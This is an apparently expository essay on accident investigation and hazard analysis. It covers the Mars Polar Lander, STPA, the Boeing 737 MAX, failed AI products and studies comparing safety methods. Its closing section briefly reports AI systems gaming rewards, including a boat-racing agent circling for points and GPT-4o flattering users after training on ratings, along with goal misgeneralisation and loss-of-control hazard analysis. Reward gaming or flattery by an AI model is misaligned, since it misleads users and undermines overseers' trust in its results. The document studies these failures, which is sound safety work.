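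They suggest two mathematical models of how such outcomes develop. One is a feedback loop, in which a change in one quantity has effects that amplify the change. They use it to model how false stories on Facebook fed violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The numbers are invented, so the simulation shows how violence could escalate but not how much of it Facebook caused.

The other model is a bifurcation, where a small change in a parameter alters the kind of behaviour a system shows. Their example is the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*a* − *x*). The quantity *x* stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at *x* = 0 and at *x* = *a*. With *a* = 0.1, any positive starting value settles at 0.1. If a new policy lowers *a* to 0, the two resting points merge and *x* shrinks towards zero, even though no part of the system has broken. An investigator who suspects a bifurcation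 should look for small changes made shortly before the outcome began, including changes that everybody regarded as harmless.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it came down near the planet's south pole. The lander was designed to fire its descent engines until sensors in its three legs detected touchdown, and then shut them off at once.

Engineers knew that when the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the software was supposed to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not specifically describe them, and the programmers did not account for them properly. Leveson and Thomas add that the programmers had started the touchdown software early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. The software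 stored the false signal and, when it began to act on the sensor data 40 metres above the surface, shut off the engines. The lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

That is the probable sequence, but nobody can confirm it because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory set up had little doubt about it, according to the laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the board considered plausible, such as a landing site that no lander could have survived.

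Leveson and Thomas use the case as an example of a loss in which no component failed. The sensors responded to movement, the legs unfolded, and the engines shut down on command. That is a fair description of the hardware, but whether the software failed depends on which document counts as the specification. The program was defective by the broad requirement to ignore false signals, and the board wrote that it "did not behave in the manner intended", but it met the detailed requirements that the programmers worked from. The investigator should record both answers, because the first points to the code and the second to whoever turned the broad requirement into the detailed ones.

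Testing could have caught the mistake. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans included a check that brief signals would do no harm. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, fully tested the landing legs before launch, but according to Spaceflight Now, somebody had wired the sensors wrongly, so they produced no signal. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When they later tested a similar lander, the sensors tripped in four runs out of five.

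The evidence that the goal was a cause is weaker. The project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder, and the board found that this pressure affected staffing and key technical decisions. A better-funded project would plausibly have repeated the leg test, but nobody can show this. The board itself warned against rejecting all of the cheaper methods.

Each answer implies a different repair. A few lines of code could discard any signal stored before the last 40 metres. A detailed requirement could describe the false signal, so that later programmers and testers would know about it. A rule could require engineers to repeat any test after they change the wiring. The board's main recommendation for the next lander was to send data during the descent, which would not prevent a failure by itself but would show investigators what had happened.

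### STPA in four steps

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before an accident. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They ask which commands would be dangerous and what could lead someone or something to give them, rather than which parts might break. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps and illustrate them with an aircraft's Autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing.

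1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to avoid, such as injuries or damage to the aircraft. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing.
2. Model the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what can command what, and of the feedback that comes back. The crew arm the Autobrake, the Autobrake commands the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels and whether they carry weight. Every controller also has a process model, its working picture of the current situation, such as "the aircraft is still in the air".
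3. Identify unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command and ask when giving it, or not giving it, would lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. Analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to what could cause it, and also consider how a correct command might fail to take effect.

For the third step, Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

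| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The crew have armed the Autobrake, but it does not brake after landing |
| The command itself is dangerous | The Autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The Autobrake brakes too long after touchdown |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The Autobrake releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast |

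Every entry must include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The Autobrake brakes" is not a hazard, since that is its job.

For example, the armed Autobrake might not brake after landing. The analysts restate this as a requirement that the Autobrake must brake after landing whenever the crew have armed it. They then look for scenarios that would break this requirement.

- The Autobrake's computer loses power.
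- The anti-skid system makes a wheel's speed reading drop to zero for a moment. The software interprets this as an aircraft that has already stopped.
- The runway is wet and the wheels skim over the water without turning fast enough. The software's process model still has the aircraft in the air.
- The Autobrake sends the command, but a wiring mistake prevents it from reaching the brakes.

Power loss and bad wiring are problems with the build. In the other two scenarios, every part may be working, but the software draws the wrong inference from an accurate reading. A method that considered only broken parts would miss these scenarios, although the passengers would be in the same danger.

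Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident similar to the wet-runway scenario. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed very softly in Moscow in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers locked, as it should for an aircraft in flight. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it ran into a highway embankment.

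The method also works outside engineering. Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a risk classification system. In his analysis, the authorities acted on illegitimate inputs, did not understand what a false accusation did to a family, and had no safeguard to stop one. A more accurate classifier would have reduced false accusations, but it would not have given the families still wrongly accused a way to correct the mistake.

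Analysts using STPA assume the worst case throughout, so their list of scenarios does not show which are likely. Advocates of STPA report that it finds more causes than older methods do, but comparative tests are needed to settle this. The method also gives limited help when the goal is at fault. Analysts can include managers and regulators in the control structure and ask what feedback they lack, but analysts who accept a commercial aim at the start will mostly look for safer ways to achieve it.

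### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

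Several official bodies investigated, and their findings support a "yes" to all four questions.

The build had faults, although MCAS itself worked as Boeing had specified. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in October 2019 that the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. Boeing's requirements also called for a message warning the pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but the aircraft lacked it because the display software showed it only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional indicator.

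The specification was the larger problem. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An early version also required a high g-force reading before it acted. Boeing removed that condition when it extended MCAS to slower flight, and raised the limit on a single movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots reversed the movement with their trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the tail again if the sensor reading was still high. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was commanding the nose down when the true angle was normal, and a false reading from one sensor was enough to cause it. The Indonesian investigators noted that relying on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements.

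Boeing had accepted a single sensor partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement and stop it. Interactions matter here because a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS and also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced all the alarms together. According to a report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee in September 2020, Boeing assumed a response within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

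Some evidence supports Boeing's assumption. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but then could not move the tail by hand. So a crew could respond as Boeing assumed, but the design depended on crews doing so reliably.

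The commercial goal was to limit training. Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and the House staff found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulators who decided on training.

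The goal of keeping pilot training short gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It also discouraged an obvious fix, which was to tell pilots about the system and let them practise. The goal did not make a crash inevitable, because a manufacturer can honestly offer short training for an aircraft that handles like the old one. It still counts as part of the cause, though less clearly than the specification does.

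| Level | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A miscalibrated sensor; a missing warning | Test sensors after installation; make the warning work on every aircraft |
| Specification | One sensor could trigger strong, repeated movements | Compare both sensors; act only once each time the angle rises; limit the movement so that pilots can always overcome it |
| Interactions | Several alarms at once; a slower response than Boeing assumed | Simulate the original failure with ordinary pilots; rewrite the checklists; train crews in a simulator |
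| Goal | A financial reason to avoid simulator training | Drop the promise; decide on training from what pilots need to know |

In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, giving up the selling point that 737 pilots wouldn't need it. When the Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again that November, it required the training along with new software. The software switches MCAS off if the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

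Fixing only the build would have meant replacing the Lion Air sensor, which would have left the same hazard in every other MAX. It would not have prevented the second crash, in which the Ethiopian aircraft's left sensor reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault from the aircraft's production, while the National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. They still disagree, but correcting the specification addresses both explanations, because MCAS should not have relied on that sensor alone.

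### Systems that do not work at all

Designers who ask any of these four questions are assuming that the system does roughly what people say it does. Sometimes it does not, and critics can miss this as easily as salespeople. The historian Lee Vinsel calls it "criti-hype" when critics accept a product's marketing and then warn of its power. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Many people feared its psychological profiles of voters, but its product was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores.

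Anyone using the function framing is particularly at risk of crediting a system with an ability that nobody has shown it to have. For example, a critic may call a policing tool "a system for predicting and controlling crime" as an accusation, but that description assumes the tool can predict and control crime.

To find out how AI products fail, Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused the harm, and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

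| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks with no sound basis, or for which adequate data cannot exist | Inferring criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation or missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability support, for which the developers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| Deployment failures | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks or uses that nobody planned for | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
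| Communication failures | False or exaggerated claims about the product | ScaleFactor, whose human accountants did most of its "AI" bookkeeping |

Engineering and deployment failures match the questions about the build, the specification and the interactions fairly well. An impossible task is an unusual problem with the goal, because the harm comes from people acting on the results even though nobody can achieve the goal. Communication failures match none of the four questions, since the repair is to correct the claim or withdraw the product.

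The paper is now four years old, and its evidence is older. Its 283 cases come from a database of controversies, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI products fail. Most involve narrow tools for prediction or recognition. Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent extremely premature, because the industry could not yet get systems to carry out clearly stated objectives. General-purpose models have become far more capable since then, which makes that part of the argument much weaker. Citing the paper today to dismiss a current model's abilities would be the opposite mistake to the one it warns about.

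The warning still applies to individual products. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing, close to chance. In the same month, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that the app automated effectively none of its purchases and that workers in the Philippines had completed them by hand.

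Before asking any of the four questions, an investigator can run a simple check by comparing the product's results with those of a trivial rule, such as guessing or always giving the most common answer. The comparison uses cases like those the product handles in use. If the product does no better than the rule, there is no point in asking which requirement to adjust.

A product that fails this check can still have regular effects. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud, and one of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. MIDAS reliably produced accusations, and a description of what it did should include them, along with how few the state checked before acting on them. It would be wrong to describe MIDAS as a powerful fraud detector that the state used too harshly.

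## How the method of analysis changes what engineers find

Every method of investigating accidents includes assumptions about how they happen. A team that looks for broken parts may find one, replace it and never notice that the design was unsafe. If this happens often, an organisation that treats unintended outcomes as errors will keep confirming that view, because its investigators will keep finding departures from the design.

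The evidence that the method of analysis changes what engineers find is mixed. Analysts using different methods produce different lists of hazards, but the lists overlap considerably, and some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The evidence that practical pressures affect which causes organisations repair is more direct. The studies below compare the error framing with the function framing only indirectly. The closest tests compare methods that look for failed parts with STPA, which also covers parts that work as specified but interact unsafely. Both kinds of method take the system's goal as given.

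### Manuals and the causes investigators report

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors investigators should consider, and the activities that make up an investigation. All eight used "complex linear models", in which several chains of cause and effect combine to produce an accident, such as when a long-standing weakness in maintenance combines with an operator's mistake. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information, so they did not limit investigators to broken parts.

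The paper's title states its main claim, that the causes investigators find reflect the model they started with. Those causes then typically become the list of problems to fix. This is plausible, but a study of manuals cannot show what investigators would have found with a different model. All eight manuals also used the same type of model, so there was no contrasting manual for comparison.

Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, came closer to a test. In October 2010, a patient was recovering from heart valve surgery at a Swedish university hospital. The surgical intensive care unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved the patient to the cardiology intensive care unit, where a nurse found the patient lifeless during the night. Three organizations investigated the death.

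| Investigating body | Team | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The healthcare provider | Five members of staff | 4 months | 14 pages |
| National Board of Health and Welfare | Three officials and a medical adviser | 24 months | 18 pages |
| Swedish Accident Investigation Authority | Three investigators and five specialists | 33 months | 81 pages |

Wrigstad and colleagues thought that bodies with such different duties might find different causes. They coded each cause by how long before the death it arose and whether it lay inside the department, elsewhere in the organisation or outside the organisation. All three reports described the causes as departures from normal practice, close to the patient and shortly before the death, so the extra time and specialists had not produced a different kind of explanation.

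Peerally and colleagues (2016) argue that two tools hospitals use, timelines and the "five whys" (repeatedly asking why the previous thing happened), encourage a simple story when several conditions may have acted together.

In the Swedish case, though, the most important causes may really have been close to the bedside, in which case three teams independently got the right answer. Wrigstad and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that investigators select causes rather than simply discovering them. A single death can't settle the question, especially since all three teams worked from the same model.

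### Why organisations do not always fix what they find

The manuals study suggested that organisations fix the causes investigators identify. The same three researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that this often does not happen. In *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), they report that many investigators stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those that already had a practical remedy. Most of the obstacles they found resembled the organisational conditions that contribute to accidents, and few resembled flawed reasoning.

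Suppose a ward's alarms sound so often that nurses stop noticing them, and a patient dies. An investigator who stops at preventable causes may recommend refresher training, because the hospital can arrange it next month. The way the hospital chooses and configures its monitors might matter more, but the investigator may never examine it because changing it would take years.

*Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012) gives more detail on both studies. The manuals offered strong support for analysing an accident and writing the report, but weaker and more varied support for designing, introducing and following up remedies. Investigators chose remedies partly by the importance of the cause and partly by how easily they could think of a concrete proposal. They met resistance from organisations that objected to the cost, did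 not want to follow the rules, demanded stronger justification or gave safety a low priority. Even a balanced investigation can therefore lead to a one-sided set of remedies if the organisation keeps rejecting one kind.

The interviews covered six investigators from healthcare, four from road transport and three each from rail, shipping, nuclear power and the workplace safety authority. The sample is varied enough to help find out what can go wrong, but too small to estimate how often it does. The investigators were also describing their own work. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010), a questionnaire study of 108 Swedish investigators, gives the interview findings some support. Respondents thought investigations were short of staff, and they disagreed about how far the "human factor" was the dominant cause of accidents.

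These findings show the limits of a better method. An investigator may use a method that covers the whole organisation and still recommend refresher training, because that is what the organisation will accept.

### FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method for finding hazards that start with a failed part. Analysts list a system's components, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In one common version, each score runs from 1 to 5, and analysts multiply the three to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125.

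Supporters of STPA argue that methods like FMEA miss software errors and unsafe interactions. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) noticed that earlier comparisons with such methods came from people who had helped develop STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, they compared the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA. Another applied FMEA using the same documents, without reading the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time, though nobody measured it precisely.

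The FMEA analyst listed 21 hazards and the STPA analyst 22. After matching the lists, the researchers counted 30 distinct hazards.

| Way of counting | In both lists | STPA only | FMEA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's summary | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| The paper's hazard-by-hazard list | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The two counts differ because two of the broader STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. On either count, each analyst missed more than a quarter of the 30.

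Some of the hazards that appeared on only one list were serious. Only the FMEA analyst considered what would happen if the switch from automatic to manual braking failed. That failure received a risk priority number of 80, as high as any the paper discusses. The FMEA analyst was also the only one to list an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. The STPA analyst listed three hazards in which the car brakes unnecessarily, and the researchers matched none of these to an FMEA entry.

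The kinds of hazard differed much less than STPA's supporters would predict. Both analysts found many software problems. The clearest difference was in unsafe interactions between components, which accounted for two (18%) of the hazards found only with STPA and none of those found only with FMEA. STPA also produced more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals, while FMEA ranked the risks, which STPA does not do. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the results were similar and that the methods complemented each other.

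Because only one person used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the lists came from the methods. Two engineers who both used FMEA would probably have produced different lists too. A better study design would have several people use each method independently, then check whether lists from different methods differ more than lists from the same method.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The FMEA analyst found 13 of the 22 STPA hazards, or 59%. If the analyst also found about 59% of the hazards that STPA missed, the 21 hazards on the FMEA list are about 59% of the total. The total would then be about 36 (21 × 22 / 13), which leaves about six hazards on neither list.

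That estimate can easily be wrong in either direction. Analysts find obvious hazards with any method, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the methods lead analysts to look in different places, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Still, a team that finds little overlap between two careful analyses has good reason to think it has missed hazards.

### A classroom experiment

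In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had the same people use every method, which made the comparison depend less on individual analysts. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis (FTA), in which analysts start from a harmful event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

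The systems were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. Every group had two hours of training in a method and up to two hours to use it. It then submitted one list of safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

| Method | Mean share of requirements ("recall") | Mean share of requirement types ("coverage") | Mean time |
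|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

The groups produced the most requirements with STPA but also took longest with it. The differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant. However, STPA led FMEA by less than seven percentage points in the range of requirement types. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

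The word "recall" is misleading here. It normally means the share of everything there was to find, but the experiment had no independent list of the requirements each system needed. The three averages in the table add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if no two groups wrote the same requirement or, more plausibly, if the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures therefore measure each method's share of the combined output, not how much of the danger it revealed.

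The coverage figures may also favour STPA, because the researchers based their types partly on a classification by Leveson, who developed the method. The results come from nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis. Professionals who have used FMEA for ten years might do much better with it.

The paper calls STPA less efficient because it took longer. But the STPA groups also wrote more, and their output per minute was roughly a tenth higher than that of the FMEA groups. For a beginner with two hours available, STPA looks like a good choice. Neither study shows that STPA makes FMEA unnecessary.

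### When a "bug" is not a bug

Software teams choose a framing each time they label a report in an issue database. Calling it a "bug" implies that the program isn't doing what it should, while "feature request" implies that someone wants it to do something new.

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects by hand. They found that developers had resolved 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs by adding a feature, updating the documentation or reorganising code, rather than by correcting faulty code.

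These labels matter for defect prediction, in which researchers train models on past bugs to estimate which files are likely to contain more. They usually mark a file as defective if developers changed it to resolve a bug report. Herzig and colleagues found that, on average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A model trained on such data partly learns where developers add features, so it could direct testers to files that change often but have no bugs. Herzig and colleagues recommend checking the labels by hand before using them.

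This is good evidence that a wrong label distorts later analysis, but weaker evidence that it changes the repair. In these projects, developers added features in response to reports labelled as bugs, so the label had not forced them to look for faulty code. The harm came later, when other people relied on the labels without reading the reports.

Whether a report counts as "misclassified" also depends on the standard used. Herzig and colleagues judged a report by the change that resolved it, but a user who reasonably expected a missing feature could call its absence a bug. The 33.8% is best read as the rate at which labels did not match those changes in five projects. Commercial teams that pay staff to sort reports may have a different rate.

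### What companies tell investors about AI harms

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks companies had described to investors, and its results seem at first to show a much larger blind spot. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

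The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. The researchers then checked whether a company had disclosed an incident's type of risk beforehand or in its next filing.

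| | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| What the category includes | False information, unreliable performance and security weaknesses | Disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power |
| Incidents | 796 | 169 |
| Risk type disclosed before or after | 67% | 2% |
| Risk type disclosed before | 62% | 1% |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the type of risk involved in the chatbot case both before and after the incident, but had not disclosed the type involved in the Turkish case at all.

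Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, the expected share of social system harms disclosed beforehand was 29%, compared with the 1% they observed. The gap was nearly as wide among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds.

It could still arise even if engineers had no blind spot. A filing covers risks to the company's investors, so harm to other people belongs in it only if the company might bear a cost. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or stop using the product, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Even if Google's engineers had predicted the effect on Turkish news sites in detail, the company could have left it out of its filings because it posed little financial risk.

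Other results fit this explanation. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. For 245 of them, the relevant passages named only the company as the party that might be harmed. Disclosure can also change quickly. Before 2024, companies did not disclose the risk type for 85% of "representational harms", such as discrimination that reinforces unfair treatment of a group. Since then the figure has been 3%, while the figure for social system harms has fallen only from 99% to 96%. Engineers probably did not discover discrimination suddenly enough to explain the larger drop. Public and legal attention to AI grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although the researchers cannot say which event made the difference.

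The study does not prove the financial explanation either, because the researchers had data on what companies disclosed but not on what the incidents cost them. The incidents come largely from news coverage, which favours large companies, and the study excludes private companies such as OpenAI. Matching incidents to disclosures by risk type is also a loose test, since one vague sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure. Disclosure also does not show that anyone foresaw a particular harm. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them.

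Evidence about engineers would have to come from documents that engineers write. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of such documents, in which Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with model cards, where developers describe a model's uses and limits. The study found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. But developers publish model cards, so they may leave out risks they discuss in private. Internal risk registers and test plans would be a better source.

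### STPA and frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models. It works through one published scenario and concludes that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the company on public documents. Each method produced different findings:

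- **System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** checks an early plan for missing responsibilities and feedback. The published safety frameworks described some tasks without naming anyone to carry them out.
- **STPA** showed how a correct decision to intervene could come too late because of delays in monitoring or approval.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** covers the ordinary variation in people's work. It showed how small, reasonable adjustments could gradually weaken several safeguards at once, even if nothing failed.

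Neither study ran a failure-based method on its scenario for comparison. Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA, FTA and three other established methods but set them aside on theoretical grounds. Their reasons are sensible, since a gradual weakening of safeguards has no obvious failed part to start from. But an analyst relying on theory alone might have expected FMEA to miss more than it did in the collision avoidance study.

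Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not confirm that any of the hazards occur at a real company. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also had only documents describing how people are supposed to work, while FRAM is meant for observing how people really work. Their results are best used as a list of possible hazards for a company to check against its own records.

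### When to use two methods

In the Stuttgart experiment, using both FMEA and STPA would have taken about 210 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA alone. For a simple device whose failure would cause little harm, the second analysis is probably not worth the extra time.

A second method of analysis is worth using if a missed hazard could kill someone or cause irreversible damage. There is also a strong case for one when the first method covers only failed parts but safety depends on software, operators and several suppliers working together. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) sorts methods by two features of the systems they suit: how tightly the parts are coupled, so that a change in one quickly affects others, and how well people can describe and understand the whole. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a reasonable choice for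 a loosely coupled system that its engineers understand well. If the system is tightly coupled or poorly understood, they should add a method that covers interactions.

Long reliance on one method is another reason to add a second. When the Swedish nuclear regulator published Hollnagel and Speziali's survey, the country's nuclear industry had been using the same investigation method since the 1990s. If a plant's investigations keep producing similar findings, the plant may have one main weakness, or its investigators may be looking for the same kind of problem each time. A second method can help them find out which is true.

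The second method should start from a different assumption than the first. FTA adds combinations of failures to an FMEA, but both methods assume that something fails, so STPA is likely to add more. A different person should do the second analysis without seeing the first list, as in the collision avoidance study. Having a second analyst may also help as much as having a second method. The team can then merge the lists and start with the hazards that appear on only one.

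Engineers can begin STPA before they have chosen the parts, but they need a list of components for FMEA. For a new product, it therefore makes sense to start with STPA and add FMEA once there is a detailed design.

### Recording what each method leaves out

*A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) uses "blind spots" to mean issues that investigators systematically fail to address. Some come from gaps in a method and others from work pressure, and they can develop even in organisations with excellent safety records. A team can reveal them by writing down what each analysis excluded.

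| Method or source | What it covers | What to record as excluded |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Single failures and their effects | Combinations of failures; sound parts that interact unsafely |
| FTA | Combinations of failures that lead to a chosen event | Harmful events that nobody chose as a starting point |
| STPA | Unsafe commands, missing feedback and delays | How likely each hazard is; whether the goal is acceptable |
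| FRAM | Ordinary variation in how people and systems work | Deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Timelines and "five whys" | The order of events before an accident | Conditions that were present all along |
| Issue labels | How somebody classified each report | What developers changed in response |
| Filings to investors | Risks that could cost the company money | Harms that cost the company little or nothing |

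The team should also note where it stopped tracing a cause and why. "We found no further cause" is a finding, but "we had no practical remedy beyond this" and "we ran out of time" are limits of the analysis. Without the note, later readers will probably mistake those limits for findings.

For the collision avoidance system, the analyst could write in the FMEA record: "This analysis covers single failures of the listed components. It excludes combinations of failures and conflicting commands between working components. A second analyst will cover conflicting commands with STPA by June." Combinations of failures are still uncovered, so the team either assigns someone to analyze them or records which manager decided to go ahead without that analysis.

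## Classifying behaviour that an AI model learned in training

An investigator can look for faults in ordinary software by comparing its code with its specification, because people wrote both. This is harder with an AI model because nobody writes its behaviour directly. Engineers choose the training examples, a way of scoring the model's outputs and an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers to improve the scores. When the trained model does something unwanted, there is usually no faulty line of code to find, and the behaviour may have raised its scores during training.

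Both framings are harder to apply to behaviour that a model learned in training. It seems odd to call a behaviour a departure from the design if training rewarded it thousands of times, or to call it part of what the system does if training never rewarded it and it appeared only in a situation the engineers had not covered. The investigator therefore has to find out what training rewarded, as well as what people wanted.

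### Wishes, rewards and results

In the 2018 blog post *Building safe artificial intelligence*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification.

- The ideal specification is what the designers wish for, which they may be unable to write down.
- The design specification is what they use to build the system, such as the reward that training maximises.
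- The revealed specification is the description that best fits what the system does.

For the hospital risk score, the researchers' ideal specification was to rank patients by need, but the design specification was to predict spending. The revealed specification was also to predict spending, so the problem was the mismatch between the ideal and design specifications.

A revealed specification only summarises a model's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many goals fit the same behaviour, so the specification does not identify the model's true goal.

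*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar division for AI agents that write software. It distinguishes specification errors, which it calls a "requirement gap", from an "evaluation gap", where the tests accept a program that breaks the stated requirements. The evaluation gap matters a great deal in training because a model learns from the tests and not from the requirements document, so if the two differ, the scoring code is the design specification in practice.

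The three specifications help to separate three causes of unwanted behaviour.

In the first case, the designers specified the wrong reward. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for items along the course, and the agent steered the boat in circles to collect them, ignoring the race. An update that led GPT-4o to flatter users probably belongs here too, since OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

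A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent to play a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

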